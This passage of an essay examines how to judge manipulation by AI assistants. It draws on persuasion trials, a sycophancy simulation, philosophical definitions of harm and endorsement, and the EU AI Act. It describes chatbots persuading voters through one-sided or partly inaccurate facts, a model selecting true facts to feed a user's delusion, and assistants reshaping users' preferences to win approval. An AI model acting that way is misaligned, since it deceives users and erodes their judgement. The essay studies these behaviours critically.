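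Easy monitoring is little help if nobody can say what counts as compliance. Every reply has a tone, so a strict monitor could flag them all, and someone would have to decide which violations to ignore. Making assistants coldly logical also might not improve people's decisions. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research by Li and Hsee that found that advising people to "be rational" may steer them away from the choices that would benefit them most.

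Trustworthy testimony and useful heuristics can bypass deliberation and still lead people to wise choices. Tarsney would therefore apply the stricter standard to an assistant's effects, rather than use the case for strictness to defend a rule against bypassing reason.

A designer who prefers a process test can set strict but narrower rules. These could require the assistant to mention the rival carmaker's award, to claim confidence in a student only when the student's work supports it, and never to choose a frame because it sells. Such rules are stricter than the standards we usually apply to salespeople and teachers, but they still allow the assistant to be kind. They could also forbid exaggeration for a good cause. Tarsney opposes letting AI systems overstate the short-term health benefits of exercise for people's own good, although many of us would forgive a coach for doing so.

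## What harmful influence would a process test let through?

A rule against bypassing reason forbids a lot of harmless warmth, but it can also permit serious harm, because true statements and valid arguments can lead people to false beliefs or harmful choices. In one of Moti Gorin's examples, James will inherit a fortune when Jacques dies. James knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if God did not exist, so he gives him good arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself, as James had hoped.

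James didn't lie, apply pressure or stop Jacques from thinking, and their conversation would look like an ordinary philosophical discussion to anyone who read it. It can still count as manipulation under Gorin's account and Klenk's, because James chose the arguments for their effect, but we can't tell that without knowing about the inheritance. If a well-meaning friend had made the same arguments, neither account would count them as manipulation, even though Jacques might still have died.

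The friend's arguments are like the sound diet advice that leads to an eating disorder. Defenders of a process test can accept that it lets both cases through and leave the harm to another safety rule. They can less easily set aside cases where people reason well from evidence that someone else selected.

### Choosing which truths to tell

Tarsney describes several ways to mislead people without saying anything false. A politician whose plan raises everyone's taxes can say that some people may have to pay more. A news channel can report one real crime after another by members of the same group, until viewers conclude that the group is unusually criminal. The carmaker with the safety award misleads buyers by not mentioning that a rival won a better one. A buyer who then chooses the advertised car has reasoned sensibly from incomplete evidence.

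Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines a more sympathetic case, in which the persuader is sincere. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about foetal development that would make Bob doubt her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to doubt it, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*, which has five conditions:

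1. The persuader wants the listener to accept a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of accurate information that the listener might see as important evidence against the claim.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

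The process theorist can reply that selective evidence also subverts reasoning. Breakey argues that Anna has replaced Bob's judgement about the evidence with her own, without his knowledge. People can discount a catchy jingle by stepping back and thinking, but that won't help Bob, because the omission has affected the thinking he would rely on. Anna's method would also stop working if she explained it to him. Even if she is right, he may give up his belief and stop trusting her when he comes across the missing facts.

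Noggle's trickery account supports the same reply, because it includes burying relevant facts among the ways to distort someone's attention. A process test can therefore forbid selective evidence, as long as the test covers relevant facts the listener wasn't told.

Breakey's fifth condition exempts many everyday omissions. Jurors know that lawyers leave things out, and customers expect salespeople to give one side, so the carmaker's advert would probably not count as rational manipulation. Tarsney's outcome test has no such exemption, so it would classify the advert as manipulative if the advert tended to lead buyers to choose a car they would reject after learning about both awards.

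Expectations are less clear when the car seller is the buyer's best friend, because the buyer may expect a friend to be frank. AI assistants seem to be in a similar position. A user who asks a general-purpose assistant which car is safest probably expects a fair comparison, even if a carmaker has paid the company behind the assistant to promote its cars.

### Two large trials of political persuasion

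How much selective evidence matters depends partly on how often it changes people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems persuade people best when they supply a lot of information. Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of up to ten turns in which the model argued for it. The researchers compared these participants with a control group who had no such conversation.

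The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, while another was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Others were to use techniques from political psychology, such as storytelling or *moral reframing*, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values.

The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, and moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, although the instructions may also have changed the replies in other ways.

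Personalisation added much less. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their initial opinion, and trained others on such data. This increased the effect by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier work by Matz and others in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

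Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with professionals' ratings, judged 81% of all claims accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at first. About 30% of the claims in those conversations would be inaccurate.

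The other trial, described in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), concerned candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to be respectful and factual, and to adapt its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. After three rounds of messages, support for the model's candidate had risen by about two or three points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

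The effects were larger among voters who opposed the model's candidate. In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to a co-author quoted by Science in Poland. These shifts were about four times the measured effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the average shift was ten points, according to the website Brewminate, which cites a news report in *Nature*.

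Lin and colleagues also looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of persuasion, while emotional appeals were less common and less effective. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates contained more errors.

Neither trial shows that participants ended up worse off, and some of them may simply have learned something. But the chatbots moved similar voters in opposite directions, depending on which candidate the researchers had assigned. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots also slightly strengthened people's support for a candidate they already preferred. If hearing both sides would make a particular Trump supporter more favourable to Harris, the pro-Trump chatbot would lead that voter away from their better-informed view. If it would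 not, the pro-Harris chatbot would do so instead. Either chatbot could do this while reasoning politely from facts.

Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects might differ in a real campaign. Voters outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot or hear from the opposing side, and few may want to discuss policy with one.

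A 2026 follow-up found similar effects in some settings but not in others. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, they gave the model a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. On public policy, the model strengthened more people's opinions than a set of one-sided information cards did, but on health supplements it strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. So a chatbot that argues from information is not always more persuasive than written material.

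### Would a test for techniques have noticed?

A test that looked for emotional techniques would have passed most of what worked in these trials. It might even have helped the persuaders, because a campaign that banned moral reframing as a psychological trick and told its chatbot to use facts instead would probably have made the chatbot more persuasive. A rule against hidden influence would also have missed the open attempt to persuade in Lin and colleagues' trial, although it might have covered the facts the chatbot left out.

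A test for false statements would have caught much more. The fact-focused version of GPT-4o made 25 claims per conversation with 62% accuracy, so nine or ten were inaccurate. But the errors may not have been what changed people's minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but not significantly more or less persuasive. Across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

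The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points, so this is only modest evidence that errors don't matter to persuasion. Still, it suggests that a developer could remove most of the falsehoods and keep most of the persuasive effect. The chatbot would then pass a test for false statements while arguing just as one-sidedly.

Some evaluations exclude one-sidedness on purpose. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tells its AI judge not to count steering, persistence or omission as false claims. If a company owed a customer a refund, its chatbot could accurately describe a slow process, suggest another department and never mention the refund, and the judge would record no false claim. This exclusion is reasonable for a test of lying, but a company couldn't use the result to show that its chatbot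 doesn't manipulate people. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses a broader classification of deception, which includes quoting real sources selectively or out of context.

Akbulut and colleagues checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. Leaving out contrary evidence was not one of them. When the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues, they appeared in only 8.8% of its replies. Yet every participant, including those who only read cards, received one-sided information by design. The experiment could therefore compare ways of presenting a one-sided case, but not a one-sided case with a balanced one.

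### Influence that builds up over many turns

Even a chatbot with no position of its own can give someone a one-sided view. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations with a user who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In each round, the user expresses an opinion, such as a worry that a vaccine is dangerous. The chatbot then looks at two new facts and reports one. In one version, it can report only true facts but picks the one that best supports what the user just said.

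In the simulation, the vaccine is safe, and each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety. An impartial chatbot would therefore report an alarming fact 40% of the time. A chatbot that selects facts to agree with a worried user will do so if either of its two facts is alarming, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the user assumes that the chatbot picks facts at random, its replies will on average make them more worried. They will then express the worry more often, and the chatbot will look for more facts to support it.

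In simulations of 100 rounds, requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the number of users who became at least 99% confident of the falsehood, but some still did. Warning users that the chatbot might be choosing facts to please them also helped but did not solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues mention two real users who came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them but continued to develop delusions.

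The simulated user had no doctor, newspaper or friend to consult, so the results don't measure how often this would happen to real people. They do show that careful reasoning isn't enough protection. Any single reply would look harmless to a reviewer, because it contains a true and relevant fact. Breakey's definition wouldn't cover the conversation either, since the chatbot isn't trying to persuade the user of anything in particular. Klenk's account might, because the chatbot chooses facts to agree with the user rather than to reveal reasons, but a reviewer would have to know how it chose them.

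Dependence can develop in the same gradual way, even if the chatbot doesn't select evidence. Suppose a widower talks to an assistant every night. Its replies are kind and sensible, and it never asks him to stay. After six months he has stopped calling his sister, because the assistant is always available and never tired. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that the harm in such cases comes from the course of the relationship, not from any one reply. They doubt that colder language would prevent it, because a plain list of options could do the same harm as a sympathetic reply if people can get either without limit.

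Xu and colleagues argue their case without measuring how common such harm is. They cite evidence that companion chatbots have supported isolated people, including students with suicidal thoughts, so a simple limit on use could also do harm. They suggest watching for patterns such as growing exclusivity, distress when the system is unavailable, or handing important decisions to the system.

A process test could cover some of these patterns if it examined months of conversation instead of single replies. For example, it could forbid an assistant to encourage exclusivity. But the widower's assistant did nothing like that. It answered him well whenever he wrote, and the main evidence against it is what happened in the rest of his life.

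### How would an auditor find the missing evidence?

The sentence "This car won a national safety award" looks the same in a transcript whether or not a rival won a better award. An auditor looking for omissions has to know what else the assistant could have said.

One solution is to decide in advance which facts are available. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) used 160 scenarios about decisions such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve versions of language models summarised the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing sales. The researchers could then see exactly what had changed between the two summaries.

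The models rarely left out more of the unfavourable facts when they had a goal. Even in the worst case, the increase was about one omitted fact in every eleven scenarios. But all 12 models tended to put favourable facts earlier and describe the evidence in more favourable language. For instance, "just $8,900" gives the correct figure for a maximum cost but makes it sound small. Giannouris and colleagues compared their test with eight earlier ones and found that none fully measured omission.

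Breakey's definition would not cover most of these changes, because it exempts choices about emphasis and framing, partly on the grounds that nobody has unlimited time to present an argument. A process test that forbade only omission would have missed most of the distortion in this experiment. The models may have omitted little because they had only six facts to summarise. An assistant that can draw on its training data or search the web has far more to leave out.

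Outside an experiment, the auditor has no complete list of facts. If the assistant searched the web, the company could save the pages the assistant found, and the auditor could check whether they mentioned the rival's award. The auditor could also ask the same question with neutral instructions, or ask the assistant to recommend the rival's car, and see which new facts appear. These comparisons would show that the assistant can produce those facts, but not that it left them out deliberately.

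A process test like Breakey's depends on whether the assistant had the information when it answered. If its search never found the rival's award, it made a mistake but didn't suppress anything. The test also depends on what the user already knew, because Breakey does not count it as manipulation to leave out something the persuader knows the listener has already heard. A user who read about both awards last week may not mention this in the conversation. Tarsney's test doesn't require the auditor to show that the assistant knew about the award, but it still depends on what information counts as relevant.

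Someone has to make that judgement, since no reply can include everything. Auditors could probably agree that a car buyer needs to know about both awards, but they would find it much harder to agree on which facts about Harris and Trump a voter needed to hear, or whether Anna should have told Bob about foetal development.

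## What counts as a bad outcome for the person influenced?

The result of an outcome test depends on how it defines a bad outcome. Suppose an assistant talks an accountant into leaving her job to paint, and a year later she earns half as much but has no regrets. The assistant made her worse off if a bad outcome is one that damages her interests, measured by income and security, but it may have done nothing wrong if a bad outcome is one she would reject on reflection.

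### Worse off than what?

Damage to a person's interests is the more familiar kind of bad outcome. Manipulation can be wrong without harming anyone, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible that any harm it causes makes it worse. On the usual, counterfactual definition, an act harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this definition into a formula. It compares the person's actual utility, a number for how well things went by their own preferences, with the utility they would have had under some default action:

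harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

If the person did better than they would have by default, the harm is zero and the difference counts as a benefit. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the formula uses a causal model to average over the possibilities.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 harms 10% of all patients, because half of the people it kills would have recovered without it. Similarly, an AI assistant could improve its users' lives on average while leaving a few worse off than if they had never used it. This definition counts the harm to those few even when other users gain more.

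The definition doesn't specify which default to use. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. She hasn't harmed him, even though he would have been happier with them. But if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for the clubs, she does harm him by not handing them over. The default changes because she now owes him the clubs. Similarly, an insurance chatbot that never mentions a cheaper policy may leave customers no worse off than they would be without a chatbot, but worse off than they would be with a frank adviser. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, but they consider it an advantage that anyone who uses their definition has to state one.

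A counterfactual comparison can also miss real harms. Suppose a chatbot sells a man a ruinous loan an hour before a rival's chatbot would have sold him the same one. He is no worse off than he would have been, but it seems absurd to say the first chatbot didn't harm him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) handles such cases by testing whether an event caused the person's wellbeing to fall below a default level. In its example, Batman dies of a heart attack, but a cannonball would have killed him anyway. The heart attack still harms him because it causes his death and the default is that he is alive. Richens and colleagues instead hold the other party's behaviour fixed. Since the rival didn't actually sell the man a loan, their comparison assumes he would have had none without the first chatbot.

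But holding other people's behaviour fixed is not always right. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who robs Bob of one dollar before a better thief can take two with a bystander who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but only the thief seems to have harmed Bob. They suggest the difference is that the bystander fired in order to prevent something worse. So we need to know why someone acted to choose the right calculation, which is the kind of question an outcome test was supposed to avoid.

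Choosing a baseline is harder still when the influence changes the person. Some researchers have compared people with how they were before they used a system and counted any significant change in their preferences as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that people also change when nobody manipulates them, often for the better, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. Their objection applies to using the person's starting point as the baseline, but not to the counterfactual definition, which compares the person with how they would be by now without the system.

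Researchers have tried to estimate these "natural shifts", but it is unclear what "without the system" means for a social media feed. Carroll and colleagues list several possible meanings, including random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's feed and no platform at all. Natural shifts are also not always good, because some users would have become more polarised if left alone.

Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid the baseline problem, but it would be too broad. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn would count as manipulative, because that system exists to change what students believe.

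### What the person would endorse

Tarsney's outcome test asks what people would endorse instead of what is good for them. Tarsney designed it to meet three requirements:

- **It should cover more than falsehoods.** The oracle at Delphi told Croesus that if he went to war he would destroy a great empire, which was true, but the empire was his own. Evans and colleagues suggested that users could guard against such tricks by asking a truthful system whether a day of research would change their minds. Tarsney finds this useful but insufficient, because people who read an advert can't ask it anything, and a capable system might discourage the right questions.
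- **It should not assume that the system has mental states.** Tarsney thinks that even asking whether a system behaves *as if* it had an intention brings back most of the difficulty. A system's behaviour might fit no coherent aim and still push people consistently in one direction.
- **It should use the person's own standard.** A test based on what is true or good might allow an assistant to hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects, so that irrational users would reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

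Tarsney calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions are deliberately modest. The person has only publicly available information, and she may have misunderstood it or reasoned badly. An experimenter could at least approximate these conditions by giving someone the documents and a few days to think. Philosophers often imagine a perfectly informed and rational adviser instead, but nobody can find out what such an adviser would think.

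"Endorse" here refers to what a person's better-informed self would recommend for her as she actually is. Suppose a patient is wondering whether to get a second opinion. Under semi-ideal conditions she would already have read the evidence and might not want one, but she may well recommend one for her actual self, who hasn't read it.

### How far is "further away"?

Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a supplement improves sleep. If she read the available studies and had time to think, she would say 0.60. A chatbot makes a statement that typically moves people like her to a new probability. We can measure how far this new probability is from 0.60 by subtraction or by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Tarsney suggests the latter for more general cases.

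| User's belief | Simple distance from 0.60 | Divergence (in nats) | Is the statement deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (before the statement) | 0.30 | 0.19 | – |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | No |
| 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.23 | No by simple distance, yes by divergence |

These verdicts don't depend on whether the supplement works. If it doesn't, a statement that lowers the user's estimate to 0.20 brings her closer to the truth, but it is still deceptive under Tarsney's definition because it moves her further from what she would conclude from the evidence.

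The last row needs some explanation. For a belief *p* and a semi-ideal belief of 0.60, the divergence is

0.60 × ln(0.60/*p*) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/(1 − *p*)).

At 0.30 this comes to 0.416 − 0.224 = 0.192. At 0.87 it comes to −0.223 + 0.450 = 0.227. The second term is large at 0.87 because the user now gives only a 13% chance that the supplement doesn't work, when on reflection she would give it 40%. Divergence is high when she nearly rules out something she would take seriously on reflection.

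Telling evaluators to "use divergence" is not enough, because the result depends on which belief comes first in the formula. With the order swapped, the divergence falls from 0.184 at 0.30 to 0.177 at 0.87, so the statement no longer counts as deceptive. In this example, the three measures disagree only about statements that push the user's belief to between about 0.85 and 0.90. But overselling a fairly good product could easily do that, and a company that chose the measure after seeing its results could clear its own chatbot. A standard should therefore specify the measure in advance.

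Choices have no obvious distance between them, so Tarsney uses a ranking. Suppose the user would have chosen option A if the chatbot had said nothing, and its statement tends to make her choose B. The statement is manipulative if her semi-ideal self would consider B worse than A. This test is easier to apply, but it doesn't count missed opportunities. A chatbot that steers people from a terrible insurance plan to a mediocre one passes, even if it hides an excellent one.

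### Influence that creates its own approval

These definitions work best when influence changes what people believe or do but not what they care about. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where influence changes what someone cares about too. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

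Tarsney's definition relies on what Alice would endorse on reflection, but it doesn't specify whether the earlier or the later Alice should reflect. With more information and time, the later Alice might return to her old view, but if she has really stopped caring about her health, she could read every study and still approve. If we always ask the earlier self, we may condemn good changes. The accountant might have rejected a painter's life however much she read about it, and come to value it only by living it.

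Economists and lawyers have debated this problem for nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, defends that criterion but admits that it sometimes gives no single answer. It works well for Luke, who wants to take his heart medicine, forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends reminders. It works less well for Mary, who will think herself better off with whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, whether it is cheap with limited coverage or expensive with broad coverage.

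Jonathan's case is closer to Alice's. He liked talking on his phone while driving, until vivid warnings changed his mind. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. His approval came from the influence itself, but few people would object to the warnings. Sunstein also cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith has come to love Big Brother, and concedes that approval after the fact may not be entirely comforting.

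Sunstein concludes that in cases like Mary's we can't avoid some direct assessment of people's welfare, though we might also look at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. The criterion still rules out some options. If a cafeteria puts salad at the front and a customer eats it but doesn't like it, the nudge has failed. But a developer would learn very little from the criterion if their chatbot left every user delighted.

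In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) doubts that the person's approval is stable. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasises what he could lose without it, and would have refused if the doctor had emphasised the risks. Sugden imagines that just before surgery, Thomas reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. Thomas's judgement depends on how someone presents the choice, so we can't use it to decide how they should present it.

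This suggests a useful check: whether the person would still approve after seeing the opposite presentation. Semi-ideal conditions include this check, because Thomas would see both sides, but they may not produce a stable answer either. Sugden argues that psychology gives us no reason to believe people have fixed preferences hidden beneath their errors. If Thomas still wavers after reading everything, neither decision is clearly the one he would endorse. The check also wouldn't help Alice or Winston, who might still approve after any presentation.

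### Which self should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose a mathematical model of an AI system that learns from rewards. In their model, the scores given to outcomes depend on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change, whereas the usual model scores every outcome with one fixed function.

In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each moment, it will always convert him when it has more than two steps, because his later approval outweighs his initial displeasure. Carroll and colleagues compare this with seven other answers to the question of whose approval a system should pursue.

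| What the system pursues | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Approval at each moment, from the person as they are then | Rewards converting Bob |
| Approval from the person at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
| Approval from the person at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Approval from the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that, and can still reward bad influence |
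| Approval at each moment, but only if the person develops as they would have without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Approval at the next step only | Rewards clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later |
| Approval according to one chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Results at least as good as doing nothing, according to every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only doing nothing |

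Judging an outcome by what the person wanted before the influence is meant to stop a system from creating its own approval, but it has two faults. It can lock people into their existing habits and views. A therapy chatbot that serves the preferences Charlie had when he signed up will keep encouraging his unhealthy patterns of thought, even if he would have come to question them. It can also change people for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his present ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

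Carroll and colleagues themselves propose the standard in the last row of the table. Luke's reminders would probably pass, since he welcomes them both before and after. Bob's conversion fails because his earlier self objects. But Jonathan's warnings might also fail, if his earlier self valued phone calls more than safety, and so might the assistant's encouragement of the accountant. Carroll and colleagues accept that their standard is conservative and that in many settings only inaction would satisfy it.

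They also show that changing the story without changing the mathematics can reverse our reaction. Jonathan and Bob, for example, each object beforehand and approve afterwards, so approval alone can't distinguish their cases, whether we ask them before or after. We accept the warnings but not the conspiracy theories, either because phone calls really do endanger drivers or because the warnings got Jonathan to notice a real danger while the conspiracy theories misled Bob. The first explanation relies on a judgement about welfare, which Tarsney wanted to avoid, and the second is a process test.

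### Limiting how a system changes people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the same model but think that a standard which usually recommends inaction is of little use, since influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good. They let a system try to improve people's lives within several limits. Three of them bear directly on influence that creates its own approval:

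- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened, compared with readily available alternatives.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy, either in total or in any one step.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.

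Bob's conversion stays within the first limit, because he ends up pleased. It exceeds the second if the change is large or fast enough, and the third if the conspiracy theories are false. Combining the limits is much better than relying on approval alone, because we can then identify an influence as bad even when the person welcomes it, without needing a complete theory of what is good for him.

Alice's case is less certain. If her assistant soothed her by playing down the risks of fast food, it made her beliefs less accurate and broke the third limit. But it might have told her nothing false and made dinner so enjoyable that she stopped caring about the risks. In that case, only the limit on the amount of change could rule this out, and the amount is a crude measure because a student who discovers a passion for Portuguese literature may change far more than one who picks up a small gambling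 habit.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the baseline, the measure of distance and the permitted amount are all partly value judgements. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, because comparing it with no teaching would count successful lessons as excessive influence. They warn that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction. The third limit reintroduces outside judgements about what is true, which they restrict to factual errors rather than moral disagreements. An assistant that strengthened a user's false belief about vaccines would break this limit, but one that changed a user's moral views on abortion would not.

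Another test is whether people can still change their minds. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying an AI-induced preference is not the same as flourishing, which involves commitments that people have thought about and can revise. The paper asks whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and can refuse or leave.

Reversibility helps with some of the hardest cases. The accountant can return to accounting if she tires of painting, provided she has kept her qualifications and contacts. Winston can't reconsider, because the Party has destroyed his ability to do so. The widower who stopped calling his sister is in between. He may be content with his assistant, but each month without a call makes it harder to choose differently. Reversibility can't be the whole standard, though, since having children and moving abroad are hard to undo,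 and we don't usually blame a friend for giving good advice about them.

Whichever standard we choose, we will often need to know why someone changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should respect, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It reports that the cause of an individual's change is hard to identify even when researchers have tracked their choices over time, because the choices don't reveal the reasons behind them. If Alice ordered salads in March and burgers in June, a log of her orders wouldn't show whether she had changed her mind, her job had become stressful or an assistant had worn down her resolve.

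Asking people would supply some of the missing information. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask its users how much time they *want* to spend on the site next month, and later ask whether they approve of any change. Alice had already stated a preference of this kind when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests. That instruction deserves some weight because she foresaw that she would want to change her mind and tried to prevent it, but it shouldn't always be decisive, since she might recover her health and reasonably want a burger. A considerate assistant could remind her of her instruction and ask what had changed, without first trying to make her care less about it.

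## What would an outcome test wrongly permit or forbid?

An outcome test would make mistakes even if everyone agreed on whose standard to use, and different versions make different mistakes. A harm test is based on whether the person ended up worse off, and an endorsement test, such as Tarsney's, is based on what they would approve on reflection. Either test can permit manipulation that turns out well or forbid honest influence.

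### Manipulation that does people good

Suppose Irving keeps Tonya from returning to her abusive partner by sulking whenever she mentions it. Tonya is safer as a result, so the harm test permits this emotional blackmail. She has also kept to her own decision to leave, which she would presumably still endorse, so the endorsement test permits it too.

Cases like this help explain why hardly any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the debate about paternalistic nudges doesn't end when someone shows that a nudge benefits people.

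A defender of the harm test could look for a harm that Tonya hasn't noticed. The encyclopedia considers the idea that Irving briefly undermines her autonomy while strengthening it overall, which would explain why another method would have been better. But a test of the overall outcome would find no harm, because the gain outweighs the brief loss. Massimo Renzo holds that a paternalistic manipulator adopts the other person's happiness as a goal but doesn't treat them as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. This objection to Irving's conduct doesn't depend on any loss to Tonya, so it would stand however well her life went.

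European law deliberately permits some beneficial manipulation, because the AI Act's ban applies only when a significant-harm condition is met. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, many systems that use subliminal or manipulative techniques will probably not reach that threshold. The law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, reports the example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to encourage people to stop smoking.

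If smokers knowingly signed up for such a system, few people would object. The Commission says a system that teaches languages subliminally isn't manipulative if its users give free and informed consent. But the harm condition would also permit a system that worked on smokers without their knowledge.

There is good reason to keep the law narrow, since a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) observes that manipulation becomes a legal wrong only when someone proves a harm that goes beyond social or institutional wrongdoing. The law can reasonably leave well-meant manipulation alone, but designers shouldn't conclude that a system isn't manipulative because the law permits it. The guidelines are non-binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited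 artificial intelligence (AI) practices* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The two outcome tests can disagree when someone else benefits. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation, where many more people register if the form makes donation the default, partly because changing a default takes effort. A woman who would have refused on reflection might never get round to opting out. It is hard to say that donating her organs after her death makes her worse off, so the harm test probably permits the default. The endorsement test counts against the default because it left her with a choice she would have rejected.

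### Attempts that fail

A fraudster texts a mother, pretending to be her son in trouble, while her son is sitting beside her. She deletes the message. It doesn't harm her or change her beliefs, so a test of actual results would permit it. We might say that the fraudster only tried to manipulate her, although Noggle's 1996 definition counts the attempt itself as manipulative action. Either way, a designer has to worry that the same message could deceive a mother whose son isn't with her.

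Tarsney partly solves this by asking what a statement *tends* to do, so that a message that usually works is manipulative even when it fails. But Tarsney notes that most scams deceive only a tiny fraction of their targets. If one parent in a thousand sends money and the other 999 become slightly warier of such texts, the typical reader's beliefs have moved in the right direction, so the message seems to pass. It would fail if we added up the losses or looked only at the most vulnerable readers, but Tarsney's definition doesn't specify which method to use.

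The European Commission says more explicitly that the ban covers techniques with the *objective* of distorting behaviour as well as those with that effect, and that the effect need not have happened yet. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that a system targets, but they can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. Significant harm must still be reasonably likely, so the ban presumably would not cover an attempt too clumsy to fool anyone.

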